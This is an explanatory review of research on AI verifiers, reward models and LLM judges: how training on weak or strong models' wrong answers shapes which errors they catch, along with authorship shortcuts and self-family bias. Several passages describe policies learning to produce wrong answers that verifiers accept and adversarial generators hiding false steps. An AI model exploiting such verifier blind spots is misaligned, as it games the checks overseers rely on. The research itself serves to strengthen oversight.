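# How the source of wrong answers used in training shapes what an AI verifier catches

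## What a verifier learns from wrong answers

A verifier is a model that judges whether an answer is right, and the generator is the model that wrote the answer. Today both are usually large language models. The generator writes a proof, a program or a summary, and the verifier accepts it, rejects it or scores it. Verifiers exist because most of what language models write has no answer key, and there is too much of it for people to check by hand.

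To build a verifier, developers collect answers, label each one right or wrong, and train a model to reproduce the labels. The wrong answers, called negative examples, may come from a weak model or a strong one. They may also be good answers that someone damaged on purpose, or bad answers that a model wrote to fool the verifier. The models that write answers improve quickly, so a verifier trained on older models' mistakes soon has to check the work of stronger ones. Researchers have tested whether it then misses the stronger models' errors, and why. The tests cover exam questions, step-by-step mathematics, coding agents, summaries, code review and reinforcement learning.

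### What verifiers are for

The simplest use of a verifier is best-of-N ranking. A generator writes N answers to one question, the verifier scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring answer.

Verifiers also supply rewards for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. A generator trained this way is called a policy, and a verifier whose score is used to train another model or rank its answers is called a reward model. An ordinary reward model scores a solution as a whole, while a process reward model scores each step.

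A judge is a language model that reads one or more answers and writes a verdict, while a critic describes in words what is wrong with an answer. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) lists gold-level performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad among the results that relied on learned verifiers.

When a verifier rejects a right answer, the system can ask the generator to try again, as Balcan and colleagues point out, but when the verifier accepts a wrong answer, the system builds on the error. In reinforcement learning the damage can be worse, because the policy may learn to produce more of the wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, while false acceptances that a policy can learn to trigger may stall or wreck training,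 sometimes even when they start out rare.

### How training works

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) used a method that is still recognisable in current practice. It sampled 100 solutions per problem from a generator, marked each solution by its final answer alone, and trained a verifier on the marked solutions. Marking this way takes little work, but a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning is labelled correct.

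Verifiers of this sort learn from one answer at a time. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) describes a modern version for coding agents, which are models that edit software over many steps. The verifier reads the whole attempt and must answer YES if it passed its tests or NO if it didn't. The score, between 0 and 1, is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO.

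Many reward models learn from pairs instead. Given a question x, a right answer and a wrong one, training minimises

loss = −log σ(R(x, right) − R(x, wrong)),

where R is the verifier's score and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the right answer scores well above the wrong one. Only the difference between the scores counts, which becomes important below.

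Judges write out their reasons before giving a verdict, so training them also requires examples of written reasoning. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers usually sample written verdicts from a larger teacher model and sort them by whether they picked the right answer. The judge then learns to imitate the correct verdicts, or to prefer them over the incorrect ones.

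### Where the wrong answers come from

There are four sources in common use:

- A weak model tries to answer and fails. Asked for 17 × 6, it writes 92.
- A strong model tries to answer and fails. It solves an equation flawlessly, having misread one condition in the question.
- A person, a rule or a model plants an error in a good answer. In a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat, "superposition" becomes "entanglement".
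- An adversarial generator earns rewards for wrong answers that the verifier accepts. It learns, say, to bury a false step in a long and otherwise sound derivation.

Natural errors are mistakes that a model, weak or strong, makes while trying to answer correctly. They are on-policy data if they come from the model the verifier will check, and off-policy data if they come from a different model.

A developer who plants errors knows where each one is and can choose the kinds. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) made errors by taking a later step from a solution and offering it as the next one. Such a step may be true, but it comes too early. This method helped them expand about 26,000 training pairs to roughly 220,000 without any new human labels. However, planted errors may not resemble those a model makes on its own. Experiments in *SAFE*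 (2026), a system that checks multi-step answers against evidence, suggest using planted errors to cover many categories and a later round of targeted training to add the failures peculiar to the model in use.

An adversarial source of wrong answers changes as the verifier changes. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), the generator loses a point if the step it writes is correct and gets nothing if the verifier catches the error, so it gains only from errors the verifier misses. The verifier gains a point for each correct classification and loses one for each mistake.

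### Why the error mix matters

The share of wrong answers that a verifier rejects is its error-detection rate. Errors come in types, and the rate is an average over them:

error-detection rate = Σₖ p(k) × d(k)

Here p(k) is the share of the generator's errors that are of type k, and d(k) is the rate at which the verifier rejects errors of that type. The generator determines p, while training largely determines d, though unevenly across error types.

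Training minimises the average loss over all examples, so common types of error influence the verifier more than rare ones. Suppose six in ten negative examples are arithmetic slips and one in ten is coherent reasoning from a false premise. A change that helps the verifier a little on slips will then lower the average loss even if it hurts on false premises, as long as the harm per example is less than six times the gain. The verifier also has fewer examples of the rare type to learn from. Coherent reasoning from a false premise looks much like a right answer, so without enough counterexamples the verifier will tend to accept it.

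The balance between right and wrong examples also affects what a verifier catches. Agrawal and colleagues found that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K, a widely used set of solution steps with human labels, were correct, although only 14.2% of the full solutions were. They argue that standard training on such data produces verifiers that accept too much. One process reward model in their comparison, Qwen-PRM-7B, accepted 95% of right steps but rejected only 31% of wrong ones. Another, GenPRM-7B, showed the opposite tendency, rejecting 74% of wrong steps but accepting only 52% of right ones. These verifiers differ in more than their data, so the group's own training experiment is better evidence. Training on matched pairs of right and wrong steps, including the premature ones, cut the share of wrong steps accepted from 69% to 47% on one benchmark. The experiment also changed the training objective,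 so the improvement can't be attributed to the data alone.

To see what the formula implies when the generator changes, suppose a weak and a strong generator make the same three types of error in different proportions. One verifier trains on the weak generator's errors, and an identical one trains on the strong generator's.

| Error type | Share of weak generator's errors | Share of strong generator's errors | Rejection rate after training on weak errors | Rejection rate after training on strong errors |
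|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Self-contradiction | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Coherent reasoning from a false premise | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The verifier trained on weak errors catches 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.80 of the weak generator's errors. The same verifier catches 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.39 of the strong generator's errors. The rate is lower because the type of error it catches least often makes up 70% of the strong generator's errors, compared with 10% of the weak generator's.

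### Difficulty and unfamiliarity

The drop of 0.41 could come from outdated training data, or the strong generator's errors could be harder for any verifier to catch. Comparing the original verifier with one trained on the strong generator's errors separates the two effects. The retrained verifier catches 0.57 of these errors, which recovers 0.18 of the drop, and that part was due to unfamiliarity. The remaining 0.23 is due to difficulty, because even the retrained verifier catches a smaller share of these errors than the original caught of the weak generator's.

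Fresh training data lets a verifier catch errors it missed because they were unfamiliar. Errors it missed because they were difficult require a different remedy, such as a more capable verifier or access to outside evidence. In this example, retraining also reduced the share of the weak generator's errors that the verifier catches from 0.80 to 0.74.

For a fair comparison, the two verifiers should start from the same model and train on the same amount of data. Even then, the measured difficulty of an error type is specific to that model and that amount of training, so more examples of false premises might have raised the 0.5 further. The formula also holds only if an error type is equally easy to catch whichever model makes it, and a strong model's arithmetic slips may well be subtler than a weak model's.

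Statisticians meet the same problem whenever a predictor moves to a new population. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split such a loss of performance into three parts:

- the new population has more of the cases that were already hard in training;
- the relation between what the model sees and the correct label has changed;
- the new population has cases that were rare or absent in training.

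Their method estimates each part by comparing performance on cases that occur in both populations. They warn that the line between hard familiar cases and rare new ones can be somewhat arbitrary. In the invented example, false premises made up a tenth of the original errors, so they could be classed as either.

Balcan and colleagues proved a theoretical result for the extreme case, using a generator that reacts to the verifier's feedback. When the verifier wrongly rejects an early step, the generator changes course and arrives at a bad step that was almost entirely missing from the fixed training data. A verifier trained only on that data can accept far more wrong steps than one trained on the situations its own verdicts create. The gap can grow in proportion to the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the set of possible verifiers is. They built this generator as a worst case for the proof,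 so the result doesn't show how often real generators behave this way.

An answer is right or wrong regardless of who wrote it, but the relation between input and label can still change in effect if the verifier isn't using the answer's content. If it has come to rely on polish, and polished answers were usually right in its training data, that relation will break when a strong generator writes polished answers that are wrong.

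### The authorship shortcut

In shortcut learning, a model relies on a cue that predicts the label in its training data but has little to do with the task. *DynaCF* (2026), a paper on shortcut learning in reward models, lists length, formatting and markers of confidence among the usual cues. Authorship can also be a cue. If a strong model wrote all the right answers and a weak model wrote all the wrong ones, a verifier can label every answer correctly by recognising which model wrote it.

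Training sets often pair a better answer from a stronger model with a worse one from a weaker model, because such data is easy to produce. One public set uses GPT-4 for the good answers and the much smaller LLaMA-13B for the bad ones. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) criticise tests of reward models that pair answers in the same way.

A classifier can easily learn to recognise which model wrote a text. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained one to distinguish between five chat models, and it was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Shuffling the words barely lowered its accuracy, and accuracy stayed above 90% after another model had paraphrased or translated the texts. Even within one family, the classifier told the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 from the 72-billion version 83% of the time, so drawing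 the strong and the weak model from the same family doesn't remove the signs of which one wrote a text.

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on pairs of answers to prefer the safe one to the unsafe one. When GPT-4o had written the preferred answer and the model itself the other, the models seem to have taken the shortcut of learning to tell the two sources apart. The training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate the two groups of answers with hardly any overlap, yet the models stayed unsafe. For Llama-3.1-8B, 56% of attempts to provoke harmful answers succeeded, against 16% when both answers in each pair were the model's own. In related data with human-chosen answers on the preferred side, matching the pairs for length and relevance and stripping out formatting made little difference, so the sources must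 have differed in some less obvious way. The experiment shows how quickly a model can learn such a difference, although it trained generators directly rather than separate verifiers, and the source of the data hardly mattered on general benchmarks.

The remedy is to take both answers in a pair from the same generator, as Singh and colleagues do for training and Liu and colleagues do for most of their test. This works because the pairwise loss depends on the difference between the two scores. Suppose a verifier's score is the sum of a part that depends on content and a bonus that depends on which generator wrote the answer. If one generator wrote both answers, the bonus cancels, so training does not reinforce it. The bonus does not cancel when a verifier learns from single answers. If the strong model is right half the time and the weak model a fifth of the time, the generator's identity still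 predicts the label, unless the developer balances right and wrong answers for each generator separately.

Pairing right and wrong answers to the same question works only if the generator sometimes gets the question right and sometimes wrong. A strong generator's easiest questions therefore drop out of the data, and a comparison of errors from weak and strong generators may partly reflect differences in the questions. Pairing also doesn't remove every shortcut. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that judges rewarded only for the final verdict come to rely on length and formatting, then invent plausible reasons for their choice. Planted errors can leave traces of the editing, which a verifier may learn to spot instead of the mistake.

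Liu and colleagues give a small example of how little a reward model's scores may depend on content. They used a publicly available reward model to score the sentence about Schrödinger's cat. The correct version scored 4.48, and the wrong version, with "entanglement", scored 4.47. A longer version of the wrong sentence scored 4.66.

### How researchers measure a verifier

Papers report the error-detection rate as the true negative rate. It has to be read alongside the true positive rate, the share of right answers the verifier accepts, because a verifier that rejects everything has a true negative rate of 100%. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) averages the two into balanced accuracy, on which random guessing scores 50%. Other papers report the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers accepted, which is one minus the error-detection rate. Gupta and Joshi subtract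 the false positive rate from the true positive rate to measure how much usable signal a policy gets from its verifier. If the difference is zero and the verifier's errors are random, the policy has nothing to learn from.

These rates depend on the score threshold for accepting an answer. AUC doesn't, because it is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

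Calibration error measures how far a verifier's scores are from the share of answers that are actually right. Researchers group answers by score, compare the average score in each group with the share of its answers that are right, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If 60% of the answers with a score of 0.9 are right, the gap for that group is 0.3. A verifier can have a good AUC and still be badly calibrated, for instance if its scores rank the answers correctly but are all far too high.

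Best-of-N accuracy is the share of questions on which the top-scoring answer is right. It measures something users care about, and for years it was the standard test, but a poor verifier can pass it. Agrawal and colleagues derived a limit that helps to explain why. Suppose a verifier only says yes or no and accepts every right answer. As N grows, best-of-N accuracy approaches

c / (c + (1 − c) × f),

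where c is the share of the generator's answers that are right and f is the verifier's false positive rate. Take the invented verifier that caught 0.80 of one generator's errors and 0.39 of another's, so that f is 0.20 or 0.61. If the generator is right half the time, the limit falls from 83% to 62%, which nobody would overlook. With a generator that is right nine times in ten, it falls only from 98% to 94%, though the verifier is missing three times as many errors.

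In practice, the ranking of two verifiers can even reverse when the test changes. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained process reward models on differently labelled data and had each model choose among eight answers per question. A verifier trained on automatic labels, which scored each step by how often a model could reach the right answer from there, got 65.9%, and one trained on human labels got 64.9%. Taking the most common of the eight answers gave 66.2%, and a perfect choice would have given 74.7%, so there was little room for any verifier to stand out. The same verifiers then had to find the first faulty step in a solution, or confirm that there was none. This test was scored by F1, which is high only if a verifier does well on both faulty and sound solutions. The verifier trained on human labels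 scored 56.5, against 40.1 for the one trained on automatic labels. This is partly because generators often reach correct answers through flawed steps, and the first test rewards a verifier for accepting those solutions.

Shum and colleagues found that verifiers with similar best-of-N gains can differ in ways that matter when they supply rewards for training. Two of their verifiers for coding agents raised best-of-N accuracy by 4.7 and 4.5 points, but the first had an AUC 0.095 higher and about a third of the calibration error. A policy trained on the first verifier's scores improved steadily, while training with the second became unstable and eventually collapsed.

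## Off-the-shelf verifiers tested on fifteen generators

Zhou and colleagues tested how hard a strong model's errors are to catch by having ordinary language models check each other's work. They used GPT-4o and fourteen open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Each of the fifteen served as both a generator and a verifier. None had been specially trained as a verifier, so no choice of negative training examples could favour one generator's errors over another's.

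### Matching the questions

The generators answered 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 university-level knowledge questions, and 901 language-reasoning problems covering logic, reading comprehension and graduate-level science. Each generator gave 64 answers per problem, and an answer counted as correct if its final result matched the answer key. The verifier received the problem and one answer, but not the key. It wrote out its reasoning and ended with a verdict of correct or incorrect.

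To compare generators fairly, Zhou and colleagues measured error detection only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once, because weak models fail on both easy and hard problems while strong ones fail mostly on hard problems. Weak generators would still have supplied more wrong answers per problem, so the team drew one wrong answer per generator for each problem, repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results. They used the same method to measure how often verifiers accepted right answers.

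### Strong generators' errors get through

Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Acceptance of right answers varied far less, staying mostly above 70% and approaching 100% for the strongest generators. Nearly all verifiers caught a smaller share of the errors from stronger generators, in all three subject areas. In mathematics, the trend persisted when Qwen2.5-72B was told to check step by step or to solve the problem first, and when the verifier was the much larger Qwen3-235B.

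On harder problems, the verifiers rejected more right answers, often because they had worked out a wrong answer of their own and compared the two. Their error-detection rate showed no clear trend with difficulty, so errors on harder problems were not consistently harder to spot.

An appendix reports the same tests on two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, which write a long chain of reasoning before giving a verdict. Unlike the ordinary verifiers, they caught more errors on easier problems. They still caught fewer errors from stronger generators.

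Mistakes in the answer keys could exaggerate the difference between generators. If a key is wrong, a strong generator's right answer counts as an error, and a verifier that accepts it appears to have missed that error. A weak generator is less likely to reach the right answer, so its figures are affected less. Zhou and colleagues used extra software and two language models to recover right answers that the first program had misread, but those checks relied on the same keys.

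Human marking avoids this problem. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematical experts marked 1,860 steps in solutions to recent Olympiad-level problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions and then acted as verifiers. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest generator, with 4 fully correct solutions out of 72, and all three verifiers caught its errors most easily. GPT-5 solved more problems than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini's errors were the hardest to catch.

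### Why they are harder to see

Zhou and colleagues attribute the trend to the kind of error each generator makes. In one case study, two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the problem is to find the probability that the sum is even. Llama-3.1-8B correctly wrote that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case among the even sums and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B, the verifier, rejected the answer. Strong generators more often make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, which leaves no contradiction for the verifier to find.

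The explanation rests on case studies like this and on one larger automated check. GPT-4.1-mini examined 98,782 wrong answers for self-contradictions, basic mistakes of arithmetic or fact, and missing final answers, and found fewer of these surface errors in answers from better generators. The check is weaker support than its size suggests, because GPT-4.1-mini may overlook a contradiction in a strong model's answer for the same reasons that the verifiers do. The check also doesn't show that surface errors led the verifiers to reject answers. A more direct test would compare how often the verifiers reject wrong answers with and without surface errors.

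Part of the difficulty may come from how generators write their reasoning. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had language models judge each answer twice, once on its own and once with the generator's reasoning. Across seven generators, the reasoning of the most accurate ones tended to help the judges least in telling right answers from wrong ones, and this difference came mainly from the wrong answers.

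Zhu and colleagues also followed individual models through training. They looked at wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that the judges had accepted when shown only the final answer. Seeing the reasoning led the judges to reject 72% of these early in Tulu3.1-8B's training, and 60% after a later stage that trained the model to write answers people prefer. Zhu and colleagues suspect that more fluent writing had removed cues to the errors, although the errors themselves may also have changed.

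*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people and language models on planted errors and found that both had more trouble spotting a missing premise than a contradiction, which fits the idea that consistency hides mistakes. The models caught 31% of the missing premises with a generic prompt and 79% with a prompt that listed types of error, and the share of sound reasoning they wrongly flagged was the same with both prompts. A low detection rate therefore doesn't prove that a verifier can't recognise an error.

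### What this means for choosing models

When a system discards the answers that a verifier rejects, the benefit depends on both the generator and the verifier. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define verifier gain as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. Let c be the generator's accuracy, t the rate at which the verifier accepts right answers and f the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. The definition then works out as

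gain = c(1 − c)(t − f) / (ct + (1 − c)f).

The gain is zero if the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often. It also shrinks as the generator's accuracy c approaches 1, because few errors remain to be removed. Verification therefore helps strong generators less, because they make fewer errors and the verifier is worse at telling those errors from right answers.

Suppose a generator is right half the time and the verifier accepts 90% of its right answers. If the verifier also accepts 32% of the wrong answers, as Qwen2.5-72B did with Llama-3.1-8B's, keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy by 24 percentage points. If it accepts 83% of the wrong answers, as Qwen2.5-72B did with Qwen3-32B's, accuracy rises by 2 points. With the same 83% rate and a generator that is right 90% of the time, accuracy rises by less than 1 point.

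Zhou and colleagues observed this pattern with GPT-4o as the verifier. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, weak-to-medium generators gained most from verification. Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points before verification and 2.5 points after, so filtering closed about three quarters of the gap. Over the full sets of problems, filtering usually closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger generator.

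A small generator with a good verifier can therefore match a larger model for less money. On the same 181 problems, Qwen3-4B checked by GPT-4o reached 95.4%, while GPT-4o answering alone reached 95.2%. GPT-4o wrote 193 tokens (short pieces of text) per answer as a verifier, compared with 482 when answering alone, though Qwen3-4B also wrote 551 cheaper tokens per answer.

GPT-4o's advantage over Qwen2.5-7B as a verifier shrank as generators improved, and neither verifier added more than about 10 points on strong generators' answers. In language reasoning, GPT-4o rejected a smaller share of the strongest generator's errors than Qwen2.5-7B did, although it accepted more of the right answers.

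Zhou and colleagues conclude that larger verifiers alone won't solve the problem. That holds for the verifiers they compared, but GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Pandit and colleagues found large differences among later models. On individual steps of the Olympiad solutions, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 86.5%, against 56.2% for GPT-4.1. The weaker verifiers failed mainly because they accepted almost everything. Many verifiers, but not all, therefore have trouble catching strong models' errors.

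How well a model solves problems only partly predicts how well it verifies answers. In Zhou and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, yet their balanced accuracy as verifiers differed by about 0.1. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, which covers multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems, found that models were often less accurate at verifying answers than at solving the same tasks. Pandit and colleagues found the opposite for their three frontier models, which judged more steps correctly than they had written correctly.

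### Checking one's own family

Lu and colleagues tested whether it matters which model checks which, using 37 models from seven families and nine benchmarks that ranged from Sudoku to graduate-level science. Verification helped least when a model checked its own answers, somewhat more when it checked answers from other models in its family, and most when it checked answers from a different family. Models better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and others in their family, but slightly fewer from other families.

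Lu and colleagues measured how similar different models' solutions were. The more a generator's solutions resembled the verifier's own, the more of its wrong answers the verifier accepted, even when the two models came from different families. This correlation could arise even if verifiers don't favor solutions like their own. Two accurate models may write similar solutions because both are often right, and accurate models' errors are harder to catch anyway.

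A second measure of similarity makes that explanation less likely. It starts from the probability that the verifier assigns to the generator's text, then subtracts the generator's average across all verifiers, which largely removes differences between generators. With this measure, the correlation still had the same sign.

Training models to reason at length strengthened the family effect. After such training, Qwen models accepted more of their own wrong answers but became better at checking answers from other families. Lu and colleagues suggest that the models already check their own work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Many of Qwen3's remaining errors are therefore ones it has already checked and missed, so a second check by the same model can catch few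 of them.

Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.68 when checking a Llama model and 0.17 when checking a newer Qwen model, so the family effect may account for some of the drop. It can't account for the whole trend, which held for nearly all fifteen verifiers. In Pandit and colleagues' data, too, Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst on its own errors, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's errors.

Choosing a verifier from another family reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that nine frontier judges together give only about as much information as two independent votes. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of how well language models detect false citations, also found that verifiers with similar tendencies to raise false alarms mostly made correlated errors, so combining them added little.

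### Difficulty without special training

These experiments show that most general-purpose verifiers have more trouble catching strong models' errors. They don't show that training a verifier on weak models' errors makes it miss strong models' errors. If a verifier trained only on Llama-3.1-8B's mistakes rejected 80% of them but 29% of Qwen3-32B's, the drop of 51 percentage points wouldn't prove that outdated training data was the cause, because Qwen2.5-72B showed a drop of the same size without such training.

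Unfamiliarity may still play some part, since general-purpose models also learn from past text. Qwen2.5-72B came out before Qwen3-32B, so it can't have trained on that model's answers, but it may have seen many errors like those of older, weaker models. If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, though, verifiers should do best on answers that resemble their own, and Lu and colleagues found the reverse. The citation test supports this finding. All three verifiers, including GPT-5.1, were worst at detecting false citations written by GPT-5.1.

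Even so, retraining might help. A model often accepts its own mistakes when it checks its answers, whereas a verifier trained on those mistakes learns to reject them. Measuring any benefit requires comparing the off-the-shelf verifier with a retrained one. Singh and colleagues made a similar comparison with judges.

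## Judges trained on weaker models' answers and tested on stronger models'

Singh and colleagues trained pairs of judges that differed only in whether they learned from weak or strong models' answers, then tested both judges on new answers of each kind. On mathematics problems, every judge trained on weak models' answers did worse on strong models' answers. Training on strong models' answers instead removed all or nearly all of this drop in seven of nine cases.

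### How the experiment worked

The questions came from two public sets. DeepScaleR contains about 40,000 Olympiad-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro contains about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, including law, psychology and the sciences. Nine open models answered each question 20 times. On DeepScaleR, the models fell into two groups by accuracy. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B and Ministral-8B got 17% to 26% of their answers right. Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-Small-24B, Qwen2.5-32B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B got 42% to 50% right.

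Each training example paired a question with one right and one wrong answer from the same generator, so judges could not use authorship as a shortcut. The weak and strong training sets covered the same questions, with 70,000 examples each for mathematics. No judge was trained on its own answers or those of a model in its own family, which avoids the family effect Lu and colleagues found.

The base models for the judges were Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B. GPT-4o, the teacher, wrote several verdicts on each pair of answers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used only its correct verdicts, while direct preference optimization (DPO) contrasted them with its incorrect ones. A third recipe, SFT+DPO, combined the two methods with equal weight.

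All three recipes used only pairs on which GPT-4o was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so no judge trained on strong-model errors that fooled GPT-4o every time.

Judges tend to favour an answer because of its position, so Singh and colleagues showed them each test pair in both orders and gave credit only if they chose the right answer both times. A judge guessing at random would score 25%. The scores don't measure how often a judge detects errors, because every pair contains a right answer. A judge can succeed by recognising that answer and never has to reject a wrong answer shown alone.

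### Four measures

Testing two judges on two kinds of answers gives four accuracies, and the four measures are differences between these accuracies. "Weak answers" are answers from weak generators, whether right or wrong, and a "weak-trained" judge learned from them. "Strong answers" and "strong-trained" are defined the same way. For example, the weak-trained version of Ministral-8B with SFT+DPO scored 56.72% on weak answers and 53.26% on strong answers, while the strong-trained version scored 58.82% and 60.86%.

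- Future-proofing is the weak-trained judge's accuracy on strong answers minus its accuracy on weak answers: 53.26 − 56.72 = −3.46.
- Refresh advantage is the strong-trained judge's accuracy on strong answers minus the weak-trained judge's accuracy on them: 60.86 − 53.26 = 7.60.
- Backward compatibility is the strong-trained judge's accuracy on weak answers minus the weak-trained judge's accuracy on them: 58.82 − 56.72 = 2.10.
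- Compatibility shift is the strong-trained judge's accuracy on weak answers minus its accuracy on strong answers: 58.82 − 60.86 = −2.04.

The results for DeepScaleR, in percentage points and on questions that were not in the training data, were:

| Base model | Recipe | Future-proofing | Refresh advantage | Backward compatibility | Compatibility shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | −4.1 | 0.3 | −1.9 | 1.9 |
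| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | −5.5 | 7.0 | 0.2 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT+DPO | −3.2 | 4.0 | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT | −4.0 | 2.0 | −3.3 | −1.3 |
| Ministral-8B | DPO | −1.6 | 4.3 | 0.7 | −2.0 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT+DPO | −3.5 | 7.6 | 2.1 | −2.0 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT | −0.9 | 1.1 | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Mistral-24B | DPO | −3.2 | 4.4 | −2.3 | −3.4 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT+DPO | −6.2 | 5.9 | −2.9 | −2.6 |

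Judges trained on weaker models' answers lost 0.9 to 6.2 points when tested on stronger models' answers, and retraining on stronger models' answers raised scores by 0.3 to 7.6 points. In its text, the paper attributes the 7.6-point gain to Mistral-24B with DPO and concludes that this retraining helps larger judges more. In its figure and raw scores, that gain belongs to Ministral-8B with SFT+DPO. With DPO alone, Mistral-24B gained 4.4 points, Ministral-8B 4.3 and Llama-3.1-8B 7.0, so the results don't show that larger judges benefit more.

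The training recipe made a clearer difference. Judges trained with SFT gained at most 2.0 points from fresh data, while those trained with the other two recipes gained at least 4.0. One possible reason is that DPO also shows the judge GPT-4o's incorrect verdicts, which SFT discards. These include verdicts in which GPT-4o accepted a strong model's error.

The training method affected accuracy more than the source of the answers did. For weak-trained Mistral-24B, switching from SFT to DPO raised accuracy on strong answers from 46.6% to 65.4%, more than twice the largest gain from fresh data. With SFT+DPO, the weak-trained Mistral-24B also beat the strong-trained Ministral-8B on strong answers, 65.2% to 60.9%. A developer may therefore gain more from using a larger judge than from fresh data.

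### Separating difficulty from unfamiliarity

Judges trained on strong models' answers did better on strong answers than on weak ones in eight of nine settings. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B with SFT. Difficulty alone therefore can't explain why the weak-trained judges lost accuracy on strong answers, because if those answers were just harder to judge, the strong-trained judges should have done worse on them too.

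The share of the drop that retraining recovers is a first estimate of the share caused by unfamiliarity, as in the invented example of two generators. Retraining recovered the whole drop in six settings, where the strong-trained judge did at least as well on strong answers as the weak-trained judge had done on weak ones. In a seventh, Mistral-24B with SFT+DPO, it recovered 5.9 of 6.2 points. With SFT, retraining recovered half of the drop for Ministral-8B and hardly any for Llama-3.1-8B.

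Each test set contained 2,500 pairs, so chance could produce a difference of nearly 3 points between two sets. Most of the eight gaps in favour of strong answers are smaller than that. Comparing the two judges on the same pairs is more reliable, because an unusually hard batch of pairs would lower both scores. In all nine settings, the strong-trained judge's score minus the weak-trained judge's score was 2.2 to 8.8 points higher on strong answers than on weak ones.

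However, even before training as judges, the base models were 2.7 to 4.7 points less accurate on strong answers than on weak ones. The average drop was 3.5 points, compared with 3.6 for the judges trained on weak answers. Training on weak answers had raised accuracy by about 19 points on both kinds of answer. Training on strong answers raised it by about 18 points on weak answers and 23 on strong ones.

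Almost all of what the judges learned from weak models' answers thus carried over to strong models' answers. They fell behind the judges trained on strong models' answers because newer data teaches more about those answers. There is little sign that the older data made them worse at judging strong answers than they would have been without training. The comparison with untrained models is rough, though, because those models scored between 28% and 41%, not far above the 25% expected from coin flips, and such low scores may partly reflect a preference for whichever answer comes first.

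The loss is also far smaller than the 51-point drop in error detection that Zhou and colleagues measured between a weak generator and a strong one. Their generators were further apart in ability, and their verifiers saw one answer at a time. A judge that sees a right answer beside a wrong one can look for where they differ.

Singh and colleagues replaced the right answers along with the wrong ones, so the judges trained on strong models' answers may have done better partly because they learned what a strong model's right answers look like. Replacing only the wrong answers wouldn't solve this problem, because each pair would then contain answers from two models, and the judges could again learn to choose by authorship instead of correctness. Testing the judges on single answers would at least show whether those trained on weak models' answers accept more of the strong models' wrong answers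 or reject more of their right ones.

### Judging older models again

Developers who replace a judge often still need to evaluate older models. On weaker models' answers, judges trained on stronger models' answers scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than judges trained on weaker models' answers. Six of the nine did worse, including all three SFT judges. On average, training on stronger models' answers lowered scores by 1.1 points on weaker models' answers and raised them by 4.1 points on stronger models' answers, so it is the better choice unless most of the work involves older models.

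Weak-trained judges also lost more points on strong answers (3.6 on average) than strong-trained judges lost on weak ones (1.6). Unfamiliarity and difficulty together can produce this asymmetry. If every judge loses 2.6 points on the kind of answer it didn't train on, and strong answers are 1.0 point harder for all judges, then a weak-trained judge loses 2.6 + 1.0 = 3.6 points on strong answers and a strong-trained judge loses 2.6 − 1.0 = 1.6 on weak ones.

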